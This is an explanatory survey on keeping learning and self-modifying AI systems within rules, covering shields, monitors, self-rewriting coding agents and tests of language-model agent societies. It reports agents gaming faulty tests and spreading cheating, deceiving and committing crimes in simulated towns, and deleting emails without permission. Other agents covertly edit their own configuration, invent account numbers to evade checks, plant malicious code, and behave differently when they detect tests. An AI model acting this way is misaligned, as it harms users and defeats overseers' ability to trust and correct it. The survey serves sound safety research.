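ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shields to several agents that were all learning at once. Their central shield checks the agents' joint action and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible. The agents whose choices are changed receive a penalty.

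The researchers tested it on four grid maps, each with two agents that had to reach their targets without colliding. After 1,000 training games, agents that each learned independently still had an average of 72.6 collisions on one map. Raising the penalty for a collision did not reliably stop them, and on two maps it taught the agents to give up on reaching their targets. A better learning method, which takes other agents into account when conflicts arise, left few collisions. Adding either kind of shield to that method removed them all:

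| Map | Collisions without a shield | Steps without a shield | Steps with a central shield | Steps with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

On three maps, the agents also found shorter routes with the central shield, possibly because unsafe actions had been disrupting their learning.

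Because of state explosion, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on these maps. Their factored version divides the map into blocks of three by three squares and gives each block its own shield. An agent can cross from one block to the next only if both shields allow the move, and otherwise it stays where it is. In two further tasks with four agents each, the factored shields prevented all collisions throughout 20,000 training games. Without shields there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other, although the unshielded agents earned more reward in the second task.

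Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that factored shields save much work only if very few agents interact. They also want shields that need no communication during the run. Their example is a line of ten cars. Each driver program sees only its own car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The law is that every gap must stay above zero and below 200 metres.

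A car in the middle cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to move. Brorholt and colleagues therefore start with the rearmost car, whose shield guarantees that it will never hit the car in front. The next car's shield is built on that guarantee and adds its own, and so on up the line. Building the shields this way takes seconds instead of hours, but it works only if the guarantees can be ordered so that none depends on a later one.

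### Shields that rely on each other

Separate shields can be too cautious. Suppose A and B have both stopped one square from the doorway, and each has its own shield. If A's shield must allow for anything B might do, it can never let A drive, because B might drive too. The same is true of B's shield, so both robots wait for ever, even though one of them could safely go.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this problem with contracts that give each agent an obligation the others can rely on. At the doorway, B's obligation might be to stay out until A has gone through. A's shield can then let A drive at any time.

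A program certifies each contract before learning begins. It checks that the obligations together imply the global law, then looks for a winning region in which each agent has its own list of permitted actions and every combination of actions from those lists is safe. Because the program checks all the obligations at once, two agents can each rely on the other, which Brorholt and colleagues' method does not allow.

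Several contracts may be safe but lead to different rewards. The agents therefore try certified contracts during training and increasingly use those that have worked well. They change contracts only between games, so the law holds throughout. For a line of cars, the program considered 12,001 contracts and certified 22.

In one of the six test tasks, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. The law is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without contracts, the runner's shield has to keep it away from the doors, because the other agents might step off their plates. If a contract obliges them to stay, the runner can go through.

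For three of the tasks, including this one, no ordinary factored shield could enforce the chosen law. On the other three, agents earned more reward with contracts than with factored shields. No task had more than three learning agents, so the results don't show whether the search for contracts would be practical for dozens.

### Laws that a monitor cannot enforce

All these shields enforce safety properties. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved that this is the limit for a simpler kind of monitor, one that watches a program's steps and can only halt it. The argument has three parts:

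- The monitor sees only one run, so the law must be a condition that each run can satisfy or break by itself.
- The monitor cannot see the future, and the program might stop at any moment. If a run is unacceptable so far, the monitor can't let it continue in the hope that it will become acceptable later.
- If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

Any law that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind cannot enforce any liveness property except the trivial one that permits every run. For example, a law might require that each robot eventually goes through the doorway. However long the robots have waited, they may still go through later, so there is never a step at which the monitor should halt them, and halting them would itself cause the violation.

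A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce some safety properties either. Schneider gives the example of a law that nobody waits more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Like any law with a deadline, this is a safety property, but halting the program does not stop the clock. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program in time, although the person waiting still doesn't get the resource. The sliding robots also keep moving after an order to halt. When both are moving one square from the doorway, the order comes too late, so their shield has to look ahead. It must also be able to make a robot move, as it does when A has stopped in the doorway and B is about to enter.

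Schneider argued that letting the program substitute another step, instead of halting it, would not extend the range of enforceable laws. Later researchers proved that a monitor that can suppress and insert actions itself can enforce some laws that are not safety properties. Suppose the law is that anyone who takes an item from a store eventually pays for it. The monitor can hold back the request to take the item until the payment arrives, then carry out both, but this method works only for actions that can be delayed.

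*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that enforces liveness properties by changing how likely an agent is to choose each action. The shield uses a map of which states can follow which, together with the history of the run, to identify overdue moves towards the goal and make them more likely. A user can adjust how strongly it does this, for example to send a robot to its charger urgently when the battery is low.

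At the doorway, a shield like this could ensure that A had at least a 10% chance of driving at every step while both robots waited. The chance that they would wait for ever would then be zero, although A would not be certain to have moved by any particular step. This does not contradict Schneider's theorem, which concerns monitors that observe only the steps taken so far, because the shield also uses a model of what could happen next.

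### The proof and the agents

The proofs behind these safety shields do not depend on how the agents choose their actions. The hide-and-seek agents used a neural network with 1.6 million parameters, but a shield around them could be proved to work without analysing that network. A shielded agent can also keep learning without a new proof, whereas Gordon's rovers had to recheck their plans after most kinds of change. A shield is also harder to evade than the test Ofria gave to digital organisms, because the shield checks every action and not just a sample of behaviour.

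Any proof made in advance is therefore about the shield and the modelled world, and applying it to a real system takes further assumptions. Schneider points out that the monitor must see every relevant action and that the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. A rule against sending messages has to cover every way the program can send one, and there may be many, some of them well hidden. Covering them all is likely to be even harder with language-model agents that can write and run their own code.

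The model can leave out a great deal. In one of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' examples, it tracks little more than the distance between two agents. If the law is absolute, the model also doesn't need to include how likely each outcome is. But it must include every possible outcome that matters to the law. In the 2017 method, if something happens that the model rules out, the game enters a "paradise state", which counts as a win whatever happens next, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

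Researchers have been looking for shields that need less knowledge of the world. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves guarantees for worlds whose probabilities are uncertain, though the proofs still depend on a suitable finite model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that use a model learned during training. In most of the experiments, these shields allowed about as many violations as a shield that used the true model. But the model was first updated only after 1,000 training games, and until then, with the most optimistic settings, the shield treated almost every action as safe. These results are experimental evidence that such shields work, but they don't prove it before a run.

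Agents that seek reward may also find errors in a model. Suppose the designers of the hide-and-seek game had built a shield to keep seekers out of locked forts, using a model in which boxes move only when an agent on the ground pushes them. The shield would have let seekers climb onto boxes far from any fort, because in the model those boxes would not move. Seekers that discovered surfing could then have ridden the boxes into the forts and earned more reward. With an accurate model, the shield could have prevented this by forbidding seekers to grab a box while standing on it, but the designers learned of surfing only when the agents started doing it.

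## Programs that rewrite themselves, with proof or with tests

A shield stays the same while the agents inside it learn, but a program that can rewrite all of its own code could also rewrite its safeguards. A proof about the first version may therefore not apply to later ones. The designer has to decide which rewrites the program may keep. One design requires a proof before each rewrite, and another allows the rewrite and then tests the result.

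### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may change any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The designer also gives it a utility function, u, such as the total reward it can expect between now and the end of its life. The proof searcher reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the cost of each operation, the rewards and whatever people know about the environment. It then works as follows:

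1. It writes a candidate program, called a *switchprog*, that would rewrite some or all of the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof of the target theorem: u(run the switchprog now) > u(carry on with the current code).
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the switchprog. Otherwise the search continues.

Suppose a switchprog would double the speed of part of the proof searcher. The searcher only has to prove that the time saved over the machine's life is worth more than the time spent on the rewrite, without calculating the utility of rewriting or of not rewriting.

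Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, running the chosen switchprog has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. Keeping the current code means continuing the search, so a proof that switching is better already accounts for every rewrite the search might find later. It also accounts for any further changes the new code will make, because u counts rewards over the rest of the machine's life.

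The theorem alone does not guarantee that the machine will obey a law. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, a valid proof can support a harmful rewrite. Maximizing expected utility also lets the machine accept a higher risk of breaking the law in exchange for other gains. Suppose a breach subtracts 100 points. A rewrite that adds 2 points but also adds a 1% chance of a breach raises expected utility by 1 point, so the machine would accept it. Schmidhuber does allow other utility functions, including ones based on the worst case.

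The machine can even remove the requirement for proof. If the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, the machine may prove that it should delete its proof searcher.

### Why useful proofs are hard to find

The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs much less time. With 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the total time. If that program needs a million steps to write its proof, the search could take around 10²⁶ steps, or about 3 billion years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber proves that the search time grows no faster than necessary as the problems get harder, but this result leaves out constant factors such as 10²⁰. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher would first have to find a proof that justifies the replacement.

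A better theorem prover would shorten the search for a proof, but it would still need axioms from which the benefit of a change follows. For example, a tool for running tests would probably help a coding program, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool designed for one setup may confuse a program that works with another. If the program relies on a language model, whether the tool helps depends on how that model was trained, and nobody has axioms that would settle the question.

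Some improvements can't be proved to be improvements, just as some Game of Life patterns obey a law but can't be proved to obey it from a given list of axioms. The machine has to ignore such improvements, and with limited time and memory it has to ignore many more. Schmidhuber expects small changes to be easier to justify than complete rewrites. For example, at 8 pm an agent with an empty fridge may be able to prove, without working out the best route, that it should leave for a shop that closes at 8:30.

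According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a practical Gödel machine could not be built until capable language-model agents arrived. The best-known system that followed dropped the requirement for proof.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues started with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. The initial agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. It can rewrite the Python code but not the language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) works like this:

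1. Test the initial agent on coding tasks and store it in an archive with its score.
2. Choose parents from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
3. Have a separate language model read the records of a parent's failures and propose one improvement.
4. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code.
5. Test the child. If it runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise discard it.
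6. Return to step 2.

The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the fraction of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves only a fifth of them. Every agent that still makes mistakes keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

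After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, scores rose from 14% to 38%. The gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably in part because the search had selected this agent by its score on those 50 tasks.

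The researchers also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The initial agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the program made no progress on Polyglot and very little on SWE-bench. Small differences in Polyglot scores are weaker evidence, since each task is worth 2 percentage points. Three runs of the full version on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

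The archive helped because some useful changes lowered the score at first. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a child did worse than its parent but had descendants that did better than any earlier agent. Harmful mutations had played a similar role in the evolution of digital organisms. A Gödel machine could take such a step only if it first proved that later gains would make up for the loss.

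Some of the improvements also worked on a benchmark or with a language model that had not been used in the selection. The best agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the initial agent. But the best Polyglot agent gained only about one percentage point when the researchers changed its model.

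These tests are good evidence of coding ability, but they don't show that any law holds. Zhang and colleagues also found that some variants scored well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their program pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 4 tests out of 10 and its descendants pass 26 out of 40, while agent B passes 6 out of 10 and its descendants pass 14 out of 40. The pooled pass rate is 60% for A and 40% for B, so the program will usually choose A as the next parent, although B itself scored higher. The best agent reached 56.7% on SWE-bench, while the two earlier systems in the comparison, one of them the DGM, reached at most 53.3%.

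Wang and colleagues also prove that a program could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it had an exact value for how good each agent's best descendant would be, on average. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. The last assumption leaves out the main obstacle to building a Gödel machine. In practice the program estimates the descendants' quality from tests, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular change is an improvement.

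In the DGM, people wrote the procedure for proposing improvements, and the program cannot change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure part of the code that the program can rewrite. They ran each version five times and report median scores on tasks kept out of the search:

| Version | Predicting whether conferences accept papers | Designing rewards for a walking robot |
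|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| DGM that people had adapted to each task | 59% | 0.348 |

The initial agent scored zero on papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The difference between hyperagents and the adapted DGM was not statistically significant. The result was clearer when the researchers applied the evolved improvement procedures to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, these procedures produced agents that graded 63% of solutions correctly, whereas the original procedure typically produced agents that scored zero. The program had therefore become better at improving agents and had developed its own ways of storing lessons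 and tracking performance.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as changing its own tools while it works on a task. That leaves little opportunity to test a change before the agent uses it.

### Creativity and control

The Gödel machine would prove that every change is justified before making it, but it has produced no useful changes. The DGM has produced many, but the only evidence for them is test scores. There seems to be a trade-off between emergence and verifiability, because designers may have trouble proving what a program will do if it can discover things they did not foresee.

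Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, examine this tension in open-ended search, which extends the idea of open-ended evolution to other methods, such as machine learning. They separate three levels at which a system can depart from its designer's wishes:

- The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, including safety.
- The explicit incentives are what the search rewards.
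- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

In ordinary machine learning, the designer usually tries to reward the desired result directly. In open-ended search, the designer has less control, because the reward is for something that might lead to that result, such as novelty or survival. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to an economic regulator. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but it produced humans who want sex and use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues consider some of this freedom from the original reward valuable, because much of what people care about has little to do with having as many children as possible.

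Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether people can steer such processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. The researchers conclude that existing experiments do not settle whether creativity and control can be reconciled.

They propose experiments that could help. One would run a search for a fixed time, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies produced similar things, designers could predict something about the outcome even if they couldn't predict each step. Another would have a search look for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that makes the robot hit a wall.

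Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) make a stronger argument in a position paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. By their definition, an open-ended system keeps producing things that become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning. They infer that a safety check cannot be a one-time event. Let R be the harm that an observer at time t expects from an output, and ε the most that people will accept. The check has lapsed if

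R(output at t′) ≤ ε but R(output at t*) > ε, where t < t′ < t*

In other words, an output soon after the check is acceptable, but a later one is not.

In one of their examples, an agent began deleting a user's emails. It had been told to ask first but lost the instruction when it compressed its working memory. Another agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

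These cases show that guarantees can lapse, but not that they must. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty alone does not make an alignment check lapse. For example, a program could write increasingly unpredictable stories, but if fixed code cut each one off at 1,000 words, none could exceed that limit. Sheth and colleagues also claim that a system cannot maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, but they give examples rather than a proof.

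### Keeping a small part fixed

The word limit illustrates how a program can vary freely in one part while a small verified part stays unchanged, so creativity need not always reduce control. Suppose a self-rewriting program can delete files only through a short gatekeeper program, which blocks the deletion unless a backup exists. A proof about the gatekeeper would cover every later version of the main program, provided that no version could alter the gatekeeper or delete files another way. In the email case, by contrast, the rule was in the agent's memory, which the agent could change.

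Separate evidence supports each half of this idea. A proof about a fixed component can hold while agents learn, as with shields, and Gordon proved that some changes to a rover's plan preserve its laws. Open-ended evolution has been proved undecidable under certain definitions, but laws about fixed parts can still be provable.

The DGM and hyperagents show that programs can improve a great deal while some parts stay fixed. In the main experiments with both, the programs could not change the archive, the choice of parents or the scoring of the tests. They also ran with time limits in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues write that fixing the outer process made the experiments more stable and safer. But neither project proved that its fixed parts worked as intended. *Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests adding an unmodifiable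 part that could evaluate the rest and halt it, but leaves this for future research.

A program can break a law even if it cannot change the tests meant to enforce it. Ofria's digital organisms could not change the test he gave them, but they evolved ways to pass it while breaking the law. To enforce a law, the part that the program cannot change has to control what the program can do, as the gatekeeper does, and not just determine which versions survive.

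Schmidhuber's reason for avoiding fixed parts altogether is that a program that cannot change its proof searcher, for example, can never remove that searcher's inefficiencies. How much a fixed part limits a program depends on the part. A rule about deleting files might limit a coding agent very little, while a fixed way of choosing parents could limit all its later progress. Preliminary experiments in *Hyperagents* suggest that programs could learn to improve how they choose parents too.

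A small fixed part such as the gatekeeper can ensure that no file disappears without a backup, but it cannot ensure that each new version writes better code than the last. Code quality depends on the part that is free to change, so designers still have to test that part.

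## Assessing societies of language-model agents before release

The coding agents that rewrote themselves all relied on a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue any text it receives. Groups of language-model agents now share files, messages and tools. These groups are harder to check than robots on a grid for three reasons.

The behaviour of language-model agents comes from weights, the numbers that training sets inside the network, rather than from rules that someone wrote. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) contrasts these agents with traditional systems, which engineers can trust because of verification, testing and known operating limits. Sifakis puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical systems at around 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years,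 without a failure.

Second, people usually give these agents laws in ordinary language, such as "do not deceive". The law is just more text in the model's input, and nothing forces the model to comply. Someone also has to interpret the law to decide whether the agents broke it during a run.

Third, one agent's output may become another's input. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) defines a harmful emergent norm as a lasting pattern in which agents break a declared rule more often than some limit, although no single agent's policy contains the violation. Alqithami studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, but the definition also fits language models that pick up habits from each other.

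### Two simulated towns

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents could talk, trade, vote on new rules and use more than 120 tools, including tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. They died if they ran out of energy. The town's constitution and the agents' instructions prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but nothing enforced these laws. The copies differed only in the language model behind the agents:

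| Language model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web page about the project. For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues count only 237 thefts, fires and acts of violence, so the two totals may cover different offences. Each row describes one run, although repeated runs followed the same general pattern.

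Claude's count of zero crimes covers only those committed with a dedicated tool. Claude agents broke the law against deception at least 18 times by begging for credits and claiming to have none when the town's ledger showed they had some.

Some models' agents behaved differently when they shared a town with other models' agents. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the agents around it.

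The drop for Grok may be partly due to which characters the Grok agents played. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town and ran it 79 times with a later Grok model. One character, Anchor, committed 90% of the crimes in one study and 86% in another. Anchor's profile calls for "productive conflict" and physical confrontations. In the original mixed town, a Gemini model played Anchor, so none of the Grok agents there had that profile.

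Hyland-Wood and colleagues also compared ways of enforcing the law. Without enforcement, agents committed 191 crimes in five runs. When agents could report crimes and have the offender punished, the totals were 267 and 260, depending on how reports were proved. In a later study that made reporting easier, the median time from an agent's punishment to its next crime was one hour of game time. Refusing every call to a crime tool, much as a shield would, was the method that worked. It blocked all 37 attempts in five runs.

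This guarantee has familiar limits. In an earlier set of three runs, one town with the same blocking collapsed because agents ran out of energy. Most of its inhabitants died even though the town obeyed the law. In another version, which allowed a small quota of each crime, agents used up their quota of intimidation and then started punching.

The agents must also be able to trust whoever does the blocking. Hyland-Wood and colleagues split the agents among three organisations and had one organisation run the checks dishonestly. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When each organisation checked every action against a shared record, the same tricks failed. The researchers were testing a record system they had designed, but they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

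### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined whether one agent's breach of a law leads others to break it. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. About 80% of these agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or to write code that treated particular test inputs specially. If an agent could not complete the task, it was supposed to stop and explain why. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. A program flagged likely cheats, and language models then read the flagged code without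 knowing which condition the agent was in.

When working alone, 7% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round the file was empty, but 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling teams that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who did not read it.

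Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats on show:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

By contrast, all 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. The 94% therefore describes one model, not language models in general. Across ten comparisons, most of them with OpenAI models, the odds of cheating were about 119 times as high for agents that had seen an accepted cheat.

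Detecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the file for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

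Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. This is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments with labels, because most of the cheating neighbours began cheating during the run and were not assigned at random. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

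Warnings worked best when they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the file had no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. One warning in the team's chat reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But if the cheat was already labelled "accepted" in the file, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid suggests that the label may act as permission, or that the file may simply show agents a method that works. Both probably matter, since agents copied accepted cheats much more often than identical rejected ones, but most still copied a cheat labelled "rejected". Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for signs that it treated cheating as permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), it scored 0.49 after seeing the accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The margins of error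 overlap, so this adds little evidence that the label acts as permission.

Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. There is less evidence from real deployments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents whose misbehaviour seems to have spread through a message board, but notes that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

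### What tests of single agents miss

Testing one agent alone shows how it responds to the inputs in the test. In a group, other agents produce many of its inputs, and a solo test may contain nothing like them. A developer who tested gpt-4.1 with no accepted cheats in view would have seen it cheat 9% of the time, and could not have predicted from that result that one accepted cheat would raise the rate to 86%. The same kind of test could not have shown that Claude Opus 5.5 would resist this influence.

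Solo tests can still be useful once developers know which influences to include. Many of Vaid's experiments gave an agent a prepared file instead of live teammates, and a developer could add such files to an ordinary test. The result might depend on details such as the model used. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Finding influences that nobody has thought of requires running the whole group of agents together.

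### Verifying combined agents

A formal proof could in principle cover every conversation the agents might have, but combining agents makes verification much harder. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce laws for language-model agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They stress that going from one agent to several moves verification into a harder complexity class.

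For one agent with |M| states and a law of length |φ| in temporal logic, a standard check takes time proportional to

|M| × 2^(O(|φ|))

Checking a system against a law is manageable if the law is short. But ten agents with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ joint states, although their separate descriptions list only 10,000 states in total. Checking the combined system is PSPACE-complete in the size of those descriptions, as is deciding whether a Game of Life population dies out within a bounded region, so no known method is fast in every case.

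It is harder still to determine whether two agents could together force a breach, whatever the others did. If every agent sees everything, a computer can answer this in time polynomial in the size of the joint model. The question becomes undecidable if agents cannot see each other's internal states but remember all of their own observations, which Dantas and colleagues regard as the realistic case for language models. It is decidable if agents have a fixed amount of memory, but there would still be far too many possible strategies to search.

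These results also require a finite model of each agent, but nobody can write out a language model's behaviour as a table of states. One method in the review, AgentVerify, treats the language model as a component that might choose any available action. Such a proof holds whatever the weights are, but it can't show that a system obeys a law that depends on the model choosing well. Only two of the 38 studies verified systems with several agents, and both combined the agents into a single machine.

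Dantas and colleagues list ten open problems. The most basic is translating ordinary language into a specification. On one benchmark, 96.1% of language models' translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. If the translation is wrong, a verifier could correctly prove that the agents obey a law different from the one intended. A second problem is that writing specifications by hand takes expert effort.

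Verified systems handle only about 5 to 30 actions, and many methods need the whole plan in advance, but agents usually plan as they go. After blocking an action, most systems cannot find a safe way to finish the task. In one study of customer-service tasks, checks blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept inventing account numbers to get around the checks.

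The remaining problems are verifying several agents together, allowing for random behaviour, protecting the checkers from attack, and agreeing on common benchmarks. In their review, Dantas and colleagues also gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, mostly because each claim rests on one or two narrow studies.

### Testing whole systems in sandboxes

If proofs cannot cover the group, developers can at least run it before release in a sandbox, where a crime harms nobody. Akkil and colleagues argue that safety tests should examine the whole deployed system, including the mixture of models and the environment. A sandbox can reveal influences that nobody thought to include in tests of a single agent.

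One run is not enough to assess a society of agents, because results can vary widely under identical rules. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' conditions, agents attempted 93 crimes in one run and between 4 and 14 in each of the other four. Even if all five runs had contained no breach, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 45% of runs would contain one. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 runs without a breach. At 15 days each, these would add up to more than 12 years of simulated time, though they could run in parallel.

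A developer may also be unable to assemble the whole system for testing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. In the first case, the organisation can put every agent in the sandbox. In the last, the organisation has to guess what the other agents will be like, and they may change after the test.

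Agents may also behave differently because they detect the test. In August 2026, Dunton reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute had tried to put malicious code into a real software project and had created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When researchers replayed the situation, newer Claude models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for the model involved in the incident, according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues. But the Institute found in October 2026 that the newer models also said more often that they were being tested.

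The newer models may be better behaved, or they may attack less because they recognise the test, as Ofria's digital organisms in effect did. Researchers could compare attack rates between runs in which a model remarks that it is being tested and runs in which it doesn't, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. The low attack rates are therefore encouraging, but they would be stronger evidence if such remarks had stayed equally common.

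The sandbox can also fail. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found four incidents in which its models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A model that assumes every target is simulated could do real damage if it is wrong.

### The case for guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for very capable systems, and that developers should aim for quantitative guarantees. Their approach has three parts:

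- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

Suppose a group of agents designs the control program for a chemical plant. The world model would describe how the pressure responds to each valve, with margins for error. The specification would set a maximum pressure. No one could install the program until the verifier had proved that it never lets the pressure exceed that maximum.

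The strongest argument for this approach is that nobody would need to understand or trust the agents. A valid proof about their program would hold even if they had copied each other's bad habits or recognised every test. A proof is also usually much easier to check than to find, so people could let powerful, untrusted AI systems search for one and trust only a small program that checks it.

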